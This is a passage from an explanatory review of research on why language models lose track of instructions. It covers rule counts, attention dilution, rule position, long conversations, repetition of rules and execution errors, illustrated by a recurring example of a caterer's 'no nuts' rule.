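Two months after Arize's post, Eliav reported what looks like the opposite result in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026). He asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always included: a range for the word count, an exact number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence, and no exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules, and a program checked the essays against the rules.

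Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a perfect essay 94% of the time with ten rules, 24% with 40, and 0% with 80. Across all five models, only about 4 of the 800 essays with 80 rules were perfect, and none with 120 or 160 rules were.

Changing how the prompt presented the rules didn't prevent this. Eliav wrote them as a Markdown list, plain lines, prose or a table, and no format was reliably best. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message changed the per-rule rate at 160 rules by up to 9 points, helping some models and hurting others. When Gemini 3.5 Flash was given 40 or more rules as prose or a table, its replies often contained no essay, only the end of what seemed to be its own check of the rules.

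Eliav and Arize disagree partly because they score differently. A model that meets each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time would write a perfect essay less than 2% of the time. Eliav's near-zero score is therefore consistent with a model that breaks only about four rules per essay. GPT-5.5's 99% at 5,000 words means each report was missing about 50 words, so it would probably have scored zero by Eliav's standard.

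That can't be the whole explanation, because Arize found that several models scored perfectly at 500 words. The kind of rule matters too. Once a report contains the required word "revenue", nothing the model writes later can break that rule, and the report has no length limit. In Eliav's essays, any later sentence can introduce a forbidden word or push the essay over the word limit. That limit also stays the same as the number of required words grows, so they take up more of the essay.

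The best evidence for this comes from GPT-5.5, which both Arize and Vasileva tested. It included 99% of 5,000 keywords in Arize's test, but met only 84% of Vasileva's rules when given seven at once. Both figures are per-rule rates. Rules requiring certain words were also among those that models followed most reliably in Vasileva's test. Across all 15 models, the rate for these rules was 98% when one was given alone and averaged 80% across all the numbers of rules tested. For a rule fixing the first letters of successive sentences, the rate was 99% alone but averaged 50%.

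Arize tested some of the strongest models available in spring 2026, while Eliav's tests included the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, which he ran with thinking switched off. Stronger models might well handle more than 80 of his rules, but the keyword results don't show how many more. Arize calls keyword inclusion a proxy and says its result doesn't prove that a model follows every kind of instruction in a long file.

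### Rules that no reply could satisfy

When researchers pick rules at random, some failures may occur because the rules contradict each other. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew up to 20 rules from a pool of 22 and deliberately kept contradictory combinations, since people who write real prompts don't screen them out either. Three models answered requests for advice under these rules. With one rule, all three followed it about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an average of 60% of the rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

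Of the 231 pairs of rules, 15 are impossible to follow together. For example, no reply can have both at most 50 words and at least 150. The rule to reply in JSON, a strict format for data, conflicts with nine others, including the rules to use Markdown headings and to begin with "Answer:". JSON and lower case are not among the 15 pairs, since JSON allows text entirely in lower case, but GPT-5-mini broke a lower-case rule while writing JSON in one of the paper's examples.

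Some rules on the list conflict, so part of the decline was unavoidable. Every stack of 20 rules contains at least one pair that can't both be followed, so the all-rules rate must be zero for any writer, human or machine. The best possible reply breaks the JSON rule and one rule from each remaining conflicting pair, which leaves about 82% of the rules satisfied on average. Sonnet fell 40 points short of a perfect score, and at least 18 of those points, or nearly half, were unavoidable.

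A reply that obeys the JSON rule loses much more, because it breaks the nine rules that clash with it and can score at most about 55%. If Sonnet usually followed the JSON rule, contradictions could explain its whole shortfall. GPT-5-mini scored 20%, far below even that limit, and showed fewer conflicts between pairs of rules than the other two models, so something besides contradiction must account for most of its decline.

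The gap between GPT-5-mini and Sonnet depends on the task. When the request was to write code, GPT-5-mini scored 44% with 20 rules, level with Sonnet. Anand and Chattaraj also had Sonnet rewrite the stacks of rules as grouped checklists that stated which rule takes priority when rules conflict. This raised GPT-5-mini's score on the advice task by an average of 11 points for stacks of eight or more rules, but made no reliable difference to Sonnet's score.

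Harada and Vasileva screened out contradictory rules, so contradictions can't explain their results. But Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that screening isn't enough, because even compatible rules all constrain the same text, and each one leaves fewer acceptable ways to satisfy the rest. An essay is harder to write under 40 rules than under ten, so a lower score could reflect that difficulty instead of a limit on how many rules the model can keep.

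Kutomanov's own test removes this overlap. The model receives a list of rules such as "lake -> stone" and a meaningless text made of common nouns, and has to copy the text with the replacements made. Each rule affects only its own word, no replacement triggers another rule, and every position in the text has one correct answer. The test needs no knowledge or judgement, and a program can generate as many new examples as needed.

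Kutomanov ran 2,958 of these tasks on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. The rules in this test can't conflict, so this model does seem to have a limit on how many it can apply at once. But 95% is again a rate for single replacements, so if errors were independent, a text that used each of 37 rules once would be entirely correct only about 15% of the time. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell by half, to 18 or 19 rules, so even in this simple task it depends on how many replacements the model has to make.

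## Why rules fade in long prompts and long replies

Even when the number of rules stays the same, a model tends to follow them less reliably as the prompt or the reply gets longer. Kutomanov's word-replacement test can separate the effect of prompt length from that of reply length, because GPT-4o mini received the whole text before it wrote its first word. Beyond about 320 words, each doubling of the text cut the odds of a correct replacement near the start of the answer to between a sixth and a quarter of their previous value. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Within an answer, the odds stayed level at first, then fell to about a fourteenth of their previous value each time the position doubled. Both estimates hold the number of rules constant.

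### How extra text dilutes attention

Whenever a model computes the next token, each attention operation gives every visible token a score, which depends on how well that token matches what the operation has learned to look for. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

*wⱼ* = exp(*sⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*sₖ*)

Here *sⱼ* is the score of token *j*, *wⱼ* is its weight, and the sum runs over all visible tokens. Every added token makes the sum larger, so a token whose score stays the same loses weight.

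Suppose one token of the caterer's "no nuts" scores 5 and *n* other tokens all score 0. Since *e*⁰ is 1, the rule token gets a weight of *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + *n*), where *e*⁵ is about 148. That weight is 60% with 100 other tokens, 13% with 1,000 and 1.5% with 10,000. With 10,000 other tokens, the rule token would need a score of about 9.6 to get a weight of 60%.

Unlike this toy model, real models run many attention operations in each of dozens of layers, and training shapes the scores. One operation may give "nuts" a very high score when the model is about to write an ingredient, while the others give it a low one. Even a small weight may be enough if nothing else in the context favors breaking the rule. Information can also travel indirectly, through later tokens whose representations include some of the rule's content. So the calculation explains how length could weaken a rule, but it can't predict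 how much.

### What the no-hair theorem proves

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) tried to work out how much of a prompt survives when these indirect routes are included. The name comes from physics, where a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it. Xiang put the same text after two different prompts and compared the model's internal states as it read that text. Since the text was identical, any difference between the states must have come from the prompts.

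The proof starts from the direct route. If every attention score lies between −*B* and *B*, no token can outweigh another by more than a factor of *e*²ᴮ. A prompt of *P* tokens therefore gets at most *P*·*e*²ᴮ/(*P* + *i*) of the attention from the *i*-th token after it, and this share shrinks towards zero as *i* grows. The indirect route slows the decline, but each extra layer adds at most one logarithmic factor. For a model with *L* layers, the difference after *t* tokens is at most

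*C* · *P* · (*L* + ln *t*)ᴸ⁻¹ / *t*

where *C* depends on the model but not on *P* or *t*. This also goes to zero, so if the text in between is the same, the two prompts eventually lead to the same predictions for the next token.

The theorem covers models that apply softmax attention to the whole context and rescale their internal states before each layer. It excludes models that attend only to a window of recent text and models that raise the attention scores as the context grows. It also assumes that the states never shrink too close to zero before rescaling, which Xiang checked on samples but did not prove.

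The condition that the text be the same matters in practice because a real reply depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for French and the reply starts in French, the French text makes more French likely, even if the prompt no longer has much influence. Xiang found that after 512 tokens, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the generated text with 81% to 84% accuracy, but could no longer detect a changed detail or a paraphrase.

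The theorem's bound is too loose to explain why models forget rules in texts of realistic length. It becomes informative only when the text is much longer than *P* multiplied by *e* to the power of the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In Pythia-160m, a small open model with 160 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the typical gap in the early layers was 17 or 18. That makes the multiplier more than ten million, so even a 30-token prompt would need hundreds of millions of tokens after it before the bound became informative.

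Xiang's measurements are more relevant. In trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, over at most about 2,000 tokens, the difference between the prompts shrank roughly as *t*^−0.55 to *t*^−0.7 beyond the first layers, so about a quarter of it remained after ten times as much text. The difference shrank more slowly in untrained networks of the same design, so training had sped up the fading.

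This fading may be partly a good thing. The text after the prompts came from Wikipedia and had nothing to do with them, so the prompts were of little use for predicting it. When Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens enough to offset the dilution, the trace of the prompt lasted much longer, but a standard measure of prediction error rose by 16%. A rule that applies to every sentence of the reply is different, because it remains relevant throughout.

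### More attention to "answer only in French"

Xiang also tested a real instruction, the system prompt "answer only in French", on replies of 2,048 tokens. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 stayed in French throughout in 31% of samples. Moderately boosting the instruction's attention scores raised this to 94%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 84% to between 94% and 100%. A constant boost worked as well as one of the same average strength that grew with the text, so the benefit came from the extra attention and not from matching the predicted rate of dilution.

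As a side effect, the boost made the larger model discuss the instruction more often. It did so in the second half of 19% of outputs without the boost and 56% to 69% with it. For the caterer, that would mean recipes with repeated reminders that they contain no nuts. The set-up exaggerates the problem because the model had to keep writing after its story had ended. In eight-turn conversations with natural endings, the share that stayed entirely in French was 78% without the boost and 84% or 91% with it, depending on its strength. With only 32 conversations per condition, the difference could be due to chance.

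These results are unlikely to carry over to the models people use for long jobs. Tripling the model's size improved its French almost as much as the boost did. Yet the trace of the prompt faded at about the same rate in the versions of the two models without instruction training. Unless instruction training changed those rates, how fast the trace fades doesn't determine whether a model follows a rule. Xiang names scale as the most direct open question. A larger model uses the same softmax formula, so extra text still competes with the rule. But it has more attention operations and may learn scores that pick out the rule more sharply.

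Li, Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that chatbots drift away from their system prompts within a few rounds of dialogue, and attributed this to decaying attention to the prompt. Xiang's experiments support that explanation for small models, but they also show that attention weights alone are a poor guide to how much a model uses the prompt. After training, much of the weight goes to the first token and to punctuation, which carry no information specific to the prompt.

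### Whether the rule's position matters

Liu and colleagues reported another well-known result from the GPT-4 years in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They asked models questions about a set of documents. The models answered best when the relevant passage was at the very beginning or end of the prompt, and noticeably worse when it was in the middle. This is one source of the common advice to put important rules first or last.

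A later test, *NoLiMa* (2025), made the search harder by removing the words that the question and the relevant passage had in common, so a model had to connect them by meaning. According to Kutomanov, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and 11 of the 13 models tested fell below half of their short-input accuracy. The caterer's rule poses a similar problem, because "marzipan" and "pesto" don't contain the word "nuts".

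McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether the position effect found in question answering extends to a standing rule, which applies throughout a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a plain-text file of instructions at the start of each session. McMillan put a rule in that file requiring every function (a named block of code) that the agent wrote or changed to begin with the comment "// @tracked". In a 250-line file, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 67.7% of functions when the rule was at the top, 64.0% in the middle and 61.8% at the bottom. Chance could explain these differences. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about six percentage points, but not a smaller one.

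The length of the file made no detectable difference either. Compliance was 60% with 25 lines and 64% with 500. This suggests that trimming a 300-line instruction file is unlikely to improve compliance much. It doesn't show that length is harmless, because even 500 lines is short compared with the inputs in *NoLiMa*.

Position may still matter in long lists of rules. In the keyword test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, models left out words from the last third of the list more often than from the first third. The gap was widest for lists of 150 to 200 words and closed again for longer ones. In another test that Kutomanov describes, GPT-4 favoured the early words in a list while Llama 3 8B favoured the late ones, so there is no single best place for a rule.

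### Lapses that come and go

McMillan found that the largest effect developed as the agent worked. Each additional function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by an average of 5.6%. At that rate, a model that complied 80% of the time on its first function would comply about 63% of the time fifteen functions later.

That average combines very different tasks. The odds fell by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics page and by 4.5% when it reworked a sidebar, but showed no steady trend when it added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern while exploring the data and had not planned to test for it, so the result needs to be replicated. The decline did also appear in a second codebase and with Claude Opus 4.6.

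In sessions with omissions, the first typically came early, at the fourth function. McMillan's totals imply that at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks contained an omission, even though the agent had only this one simple comment to remember.

After the first omission, the agent still wrote the comment in 55% of the remaining functions. Without the instruction file, the models wrote it in none of 1,669 functions, so if the rule had been erased, compliance should have dropped to zero and stayed there. The information must have remained available, though the agent could also have copied the comment from functions it had already written instead of relying on the file each time. Either way, the rule seems to have a new chance of affecting each function, and sometimes its influence is too weak to change the result.

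Compliance also rose somewhat towards the end of long sessions, but McMillan traced most of this rise to the kinds of file the agent was writing by then, rather than to the agent remembering the rule again. Page and layout files had high compliance throughout. In the analytics task, compliance in component files, which hold the reusable parts of a page, fell from 98% early on to 66% and then 14%. Component files recovered only in the login task, where compliance rose from 55% to 84%.

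### Fifty turns of conversation

In a coding session, the agent works alone for a long time after reading the rule, whereas in a conversation the user also keeps adding text. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in simulated 50-turn conversations, using rules taken from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns. When the user gave one rule at the start, average compliance fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. For Gemini, the best of the eleven, the decline was at most 12%. With three rules at the start, the average decline was 38%, and Gemini's was 25%.

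A language model judged the replies. In a trial on known examples, it wrongly rejected about 12% of the replies that followed the rule, so true compliance was probably higher. These errors are unlikely to have caused the decline, because the model judged each reply separately. A more serious concern is that the software dropped the oldest turns when a conversation became too long for the model being tested, which may sometimes have removed the rule itself. But average compliance also fell by 27% in conversations where the user kept adding or replacing rules, so that every active rule was at most 15 turns old. Lost text therefore can't be the whole explanation.

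When the user replaced a rule, even late in the conversation, compliance with the new rule started as high as it had been on the first turn, then fell faster than it had after the first rule. Simple dilution does not easily explain the high start. In the toy calculation, a new token competes with the whole context just as an old one does, so a rule given at turn 41 should be weak from the start. The models evidently give more weight to recent text, and a rule's distance from the current reply matters more than the total length of the conversation.

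The earlier replies may explain some of that. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) edited the history of conversations of up to 50 turns so that the earlier replies either all followed a rule or all broke it, with nearly the same length in both versions. Four older models, from the Gemma and Llama 3 families, complied much more often when the earlier replies had complied. The two smaller models followed the rule after a history of compliant replies even if the rule itself never appeared. A long conversation can therefore help or hurt compliance, depending on whether the earlier replies followed the rule. This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

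Newer models can do considerably better with a single simple rule, as the lighthouse test showed. But the models that never dropped the required line in that test also had it in their context from every earlier reply, which would have helped.

### Old values that get in the way

Long conversations also accumulate information that no longer applies. If the caterer changes the number of guests from 120 to 140 and then to 110, all three figures stay in the context, and the model has to use the last one. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested an extreme version of this by giving models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: seascape", and asking for the latest value of each. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by about the same amount each time that number doubled. With few updates, the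 wrong answers were mostly values from just before the correct one. With more updates, the models gave much older values, and eventually some that had never appeared. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped only slightly.

More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version in which the stream stayed the same length and only the number of categories they asked about changed. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories and right less than 5% of the time with 46. They conclude that interference does harm independently of length. The result does show that length isn't the only problem, but the number of outdated values in the stream stayed the same while the amount the model had to report changed. The drop in accuracy therefore looks more like the effect of adding rules than like interference from old values.

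Wang and Sun also compared 30 open models that answered without thinking. Larger models resisted interference better, while context window length made no detectable difference. Together, the two factors accounted for only about 26% of the variation. A bigger window evidently lets a model take in more revisions but doesn't help it pick out the current one. Ordinary conversations contain far fewer revisions than this test. In SEQUOR, models handled a replacement rule well at first, even after several earlier replacements.

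### When the reply itself is long

The caterer could also ask for a book of recipes, with different rules for particular chapters. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing texts of up to 500 sections. Some sections had to begin with a specified letter, contain a specified keyword and keep to a specified theme. The longest task included 100 such sections, and no model met the requirements in more than 40 of them. Most of the models were from 2024 and early 2025.

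Much of this shortfall came from models leaving out whole sections, rather than forgetting the rules for particular ones. In a simpler task that asked for 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote seven on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. Other models jumped from an early section straight to the last.

He and colleagues also measured the attention of two small Qwen models to the requirements as the models wrote a 40-section diary. Attention rose sharply at the start of each new section and then dropped. In the smaller model, these peaks stopped after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. This fits the idea that a model has to draw on the rules again for each part of a long reply. But the researchers treat it as a correlation, and the loss of attention could be a result of the repetition instead of its cause.

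They then prevented the model from ending its reply before the last section and made the next section title much more likely once a section was long enough. Qwen2.5-7B went from an average of 445 words to 15,651 with no change in its story-quality score, so it could write much more than it normally did. The comparison used simple prompts, though, so it doesn't show whether the model would have followed a separate rule for each section.

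*LongGenBench*, an earlier test, more clearly separates stopping early from losing the rules. By Kutomanov's account, Qwen2-72B met only 24% of the requirements tied to particular places in its 16,000-token answers, even though it wrote 94.3% of the required parts. GPT-5.5's near-perfect keyword reports for Arize don't settle whether newer models have overcome this problem, because a keyword can go anywhere in a report, unlike a rule that applies to a specific chapter.

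## What repeating a rule does and does not do

When a model seems to forget a rule, the obvious response is to state it again, as the caterer did when she wrote "no nuts" three times. The effect depends on what the user repeats and where. A user can paste the whole prompt twice, restate one rule just before the reply, or restate everything with each new message. Writing a rule in capitals or marking it "very important" emphasizes the rule without repeating it.

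### Why a second copy can help

One reason is the causal mask, which prevents tokens from drawing on later ones. The caterer's first "no nuts" comes before her list of dishes, so its tokens can't draw on the list, but the tokens of her last "no nuts" can. Those later tokens may therefore carry more specific information that the recipe tokens can draw on, such as which dishes the ban affects.

The other reason is that several copies of a rule together get more attention than one. In the earlier toy calculation, one rule token got 1.5% of the attention weight among 10,000 other tokens. Three copies would get 4.3% between them. Pasting in the whole prompt twice doesn't increase the rule's total share, because everything else doubles too. If doubling the prompt helps, it is probably because the model can attend to the first copy while encoding the second.

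### Repeating the whole prompt

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven models from early 2025 and before, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model on seven sets of questions, three of them in two different orders, for 70 tests in all. When the models answered without working through the problem first, doubling the prompt significantly raised accuracy in 47 tests and significantly lowered it in none. The significance threshold was a lenient 10%, but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, split about evenly between gains and losses.

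The pattern of gains fits the causal-mask explanation. In multiple-choice tests, doubling the prompt helped more when the options came before the question, so that the model first had to encode them without knowing the question. The gains were especially large in a test that listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. A second copy lets the model process every name with the question already in context, which a single copy can't do because the question comes after the names. A third copy often helped further on this test.

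Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompt with full stops to the length of the doubled version. This brought no improvement, so the gain came from the repeated text, not the extra tokens.

The benefit of doubling the prompt mostly disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step. Doubling then helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They point out that step-by-step answers often begin by restating parts of the question, so the model is already repeating them. Models that think before answering probably have less to gain from a doubled prompt for the same reason.

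Nearly all of these tests ask for one short answer, such as a letter or a number. The model has to apply the caterer's rule to every ingredient list in a reply several pages long, and reading the prompt better doesn't guarantee that it will.

The effect of repetition also depends on which part of the prompt the user repeats. Leviathan and colleagues mention an experiment by Shaier (2024) in which repeating only the question brought no gain. If both copies of the question came after the material it asked about, the model would still have encoded that material without seeing the question. But Leviathan and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that asking a model to re-read the question improved its reasoning, so the evidence on partial repetition is mixed.

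### Restating rules just before the reply

Two experiments that Kutomanov summarises are closer to the caterer's problem, because they measure whether models follow rules. In MMMT-IF, a test from 2024, a model answers questions about images over as many as 20 turns. Between questions, the user adds rules about the form of the answers, such as their length or the first letter of a sentence, and up to six apply at once. Averaged over three models, the per-rule compliance rate fell from 81% on the first turn to 64% on the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the rate by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

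This repetition brings the rules closer to the reply, but it also gathers them from across the conversation. The caterer's rules are already together on two pages, so she might gain less. A reminder also can't help with a rule the model is unable to follow. Gemini 1.5 Pro met only 68% of the requirements even when just one rule applied.

Mittal (2026) combined formatting rules with a second task, which ranged from answering a question to solving a chain of arithmetic problems. The extra work lowered compliance by 2% to 21%. Models became much less likely to follow every rule as the number of rules grew, but repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%. The extra work reduced compliance most for rules about the end of the reply and hardly at all for bans. That may be partly because a model often wouldn't have done the banned thing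 anyway.

A late reminder also helps when something else in the context contradicts the rule. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed conflicting instructions inside realistic material for an agent, including a 200-word system prompt, a file and a page of saved notes. Models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and thinking setting. For the same reason, one careless remark at the end of a user's prompt may outweigh several earlier statements of a rule.

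McMillan found no clear benefit from putting a rule at the bottom of a coding agent's instruction file. That doesn't contradict these results, because even the last line of the file was soon far from the code the agent was writing. Putting a rule near the end helps only if it is near the end of everything the model has read and written so far.

There is less evidence about emphasis. Putting a rule in capitals changes its tokens but not its position or the number of copies, so it can help only if training has taught the model to give such text more weight. Danskiii's experience with "very important" rules is evidence against that, while the firmer wording in the career-reflection trial is weak evidence for it. Emphasis also loses its effect if the user applies it to everything, because the emphasised rules then compete for attention.

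### Restating a task that arrives in pieces

Users often give their requirements one at a time in a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured how much this hurts models' performance. They split complete tasks into pieces and had GPT-4o mini play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user asks how much profit a friend made on his house, and only later mentions the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value.

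Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower when the task arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived all at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when the same pieces arrived as a list in one message. The best runs on a given task were only about 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. In a typical failure, the model answered early by guessing what the user hadn't yet said, then kept building on that answer after the missing information arrived.

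In two of the conditions, Laban and colleagues tested whether restating would help GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the four kinds of task that have a clearly right answer. In one, the conversation ran as before, and the user then listed all the pieces again in a final message. In the other, every message after the first began with "Just to reiterate", followed by everything the user had said so far. The percentages in brackets give the share of the lost points that restating recovered.

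| Model | Everything at once | Piece by piece | Final recap added | Everything restated each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 76.6 (52%) | 65.3 (18%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 66.5 (44%) | 61.8 (31%) |

GPT-4o scored 33.9 points lower when it received the task piecemeal over a conversation, and restating everything each turn recovered 6.2 of those points. GPT-4o mini lost 36.4 points and recovered 11.4. Laban and colleagues say that restating each turn recovers 15% to 20% of the loss, but that range fits only GPT-4o.

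The recap looks better partly because it also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and gave it another attempt. Each conversation was scored by its best answer, so an extra attempt could raise the score but not lower it.

Even so, the recap did much worse than a fresh start. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the pieces as a list in a single message, but 76.6 when it received nearly the same list at the end of a conversation. The list was complete in both cases and nothing came after it, so the 14-point gap probably comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. For GPT-4o mini, the gap was 18 points. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new chat with all their requirements in one message. A more general reminder in the system prompt, that the user might not give all the information at once and that the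 model could ask for clarification, raised GPT-4o's score by only about one point.

Newer models still lose accuracy when a task is given piecemeal. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the main comparison on more recent models and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. The reported results cover only the basic piecemeal condition, so they don't show whether restating has become more effective.

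*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reran both restating conditions, but on older models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B). These models answered questions using documents found by a search system, and restating affected the search as well as the model. With BM25, a keyword-matching method, searching with the recap found less supporting evidence than searching with the last message of the original conversation.

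Training can help more than reminders do. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait for missing information, then answer as they would have if the whole task had come in one message. Llama 3.1 8B's score on tasks split across several messages rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, so the loss isn't a fixed limit of how these models read a conversation.

### Repetition that works against a rule

The wrong answers in Laban's conversations are also a kind of repetition, and they can make the model less likely to follow the rule. Camassa and Shiller (2026) measured how strong this effect can be in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. In their test, a user tells the model to answer every question in a certain way, for example with the word "USA". The researchers then insert 1 to 50 replies in which the model appears to have answered "EU", and ask one more question.

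With fixed answers like these, 13 models followed the instruction in an average of 27% of trials. After only three contrary replies, seven of the 13 followed it no more than half the time. Llama 3.3 70B followed it in 99% of trials and Qwen3 235B in 1%. Scores on a test of scientific knowledge didn't predict which models would keep following the instruction.

Models did better, at 43%, when the instruction required a full reply, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French. A follow-up on three models suggests that this was because the text was more varied. Labelling each question "science" or "humanities" was about as fragile as repeating a fixed word, even though the model had to read the question to label it, while writing a few sentences of varied facts was much more robust. If this holds for other work, a rule about a fixed phrase or a heading is easier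 to lose this way than a rule about the style of whole recipes.

The content of the instruction also mattered. In pairs of fixed answers where one was true or friendly and the other false or hostile, Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to give the true or friendly answer in 87% of trials, but followed instructions to give the false or hostile one in 6%. A pattern that contradicts the instruction evidently has more influence when it matches what the model would tend to write anyway.

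Thinking raised the rate at which GPT-5.2 followed fixed-answer instructions from either 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures) to 64%. For instructions that required full replies, the rate rose from 57% to 92%. Hermes-4 70B improved even more with thinking, though it sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then wrote the other answer.

One part of the study came close to testing a late reminder. Just before the final question, the researchers restated both the instruction and the pattern by asking the model to predict which it would follow. GPT-5.2 then followed the instruction 23 percentage points more often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 27 points less often. Sonnet had predicted in only 5% of trials that it would follow the instruction, and each prediction became part of its context. Across all the models, the average effect was close to zero. A reminder may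 therefore not help much if it also names the wrong behaviour or prompts the model to write about it.

The set-up is artificial, because the user lets up to 50 wrong answers pass without objecting. A person reading such a conversation might reasonably conclude that the instruction no longer applied. But milder versions of this are common in long chats, where a user corrects the first few lapses and then gives up.

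In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied a case where the context explicitly labels the pattern as wrong. When an agent makes a faulty tool call, the software normally adds the call and the error message to the context so that the model can correct itself. This made six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, more likely to repeat the failed call. Its probability among four candidate calls rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the increase remained when a neutral message replaced the error message, so the models were mainly copying text from the context.

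Telling the models not to repeat a failed call had almost no effect. The probability of the call rose by about 7%, and the margin of error included zero. An error message that quoted the call, adding another copy of it, roughly doubled the probability. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed about three quarters of the original effect.

The instruction did somewhat better when one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, worked through 24 tasks on its own. Repeats fell from 31% of failed calls to 24%, which could be chance. The model also solved 58% of the tasks instead of 42%, but Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. Software that blocked the exact text of failed calls cut repeats to 8% but didn't help the model solve more tasks.

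These models are very small by 2026 standards, and within each family the larger model copied less, so the result can't show that a ban would be useless with a large model. Gumaan links the result to earlier findings that naming something in a prompt can make it more likely to appear even if the prompt forbids it. If that applies here, the rule "no nuts" could make nuts more likely. But the instruction in this experiment referred to failed calls in general and didn't quote them. The experiment also doesn't test whether writing a forbidden word three times is worse than writing it once, and Mittal's results suggest that models handle bans fairly well.

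### Why "no nuts" could fail three times

Stating a rule three times adds some attention to it, but the three statements tend to fail together. Many recipes pair beetroot with walnuts, and if that association is strong enough to outweigh one "no nuts" when the model reaches the tartlets, it will often outweigh the other two as well. If each statement had a 10% chance of having no effect, all three would fail in one reply in a thousand if they worked independently, and more often than that if they didn't.

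The copies are also all in the prompt, so a long reply puts distance between them and the recipe. In the toy calculation, making the text three times as long cancels the benefit of stating the rule three times, because three copies among 30,000 other tokens get the same share of attention as one copy among 10,000. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it shows why a number of repetitions that works for a short reply may be too few for a long one.

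Other text in the context may make the model more likely to include nuts. Suppose the caterer pasted in last year's tartlet recipe, which contains walnuts, to show the style she wanted. The model may then copy the walnuts along with the style. Judging by Gumaan's experiment, deleting the walnuts from that recipe would help more than writing "no nuts" a fourth time. Once several replies in a conversation have included nuts, starting a new chat with a corrected prompt is likely to work better than complaining again.

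For other rules, repetition doesn't address the cause of the error. Repeating a length limit can't enable a model to count 200 characters. If a model swaps mackerel for salmon, a second request might show that the caterer meant it, but the model had already registered the first. If the model has misunderstood a rule, as apparently happened with the game builder's ban on submitting scores, repeating it may reinforce the mistake.

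Another copy of "no nuts" would probably help most in the reply itself. The caterer could ask the model to start each recipe with a line naming the allergens to avoid, so the rule appears again a few words before each ingredient list.

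## Errors in long tasks where every step is given

The wrong total in the caterer's plan is an execution error, which is a mistake in a step that the prompt asks for and that the model can do in isolation. A GPT-4-era model could easily add 120 and 90 if that were the whole task. Repeating an instruction would not have corrected the total.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, distinguish execution from knowledge and planning. Knowledge is information about the steps and how to combine them, while planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order. To total the portions, a model has to know how to add (knowledge), decide to work through the list of dishes (planning), and get every addition right (execution).

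### The argument that execution is what fails

Sinha and colleagues were responding to a dispute about how models perform on puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) had reported that thinking models solved small puzzles but failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. The Apple team saw this as a sign of basic limits in the models' reasoning.

The reply relies on the division of a task into knowledge, planning and execution. If a prompt supplies the knowledge and the plan, the model can fail only at execution. Models that carry out one step almost perfectly still fail when a task has many such steps. Execution errors alone can therefore make a model fail a long task, so such a failure doesn't show that the model can't reason.

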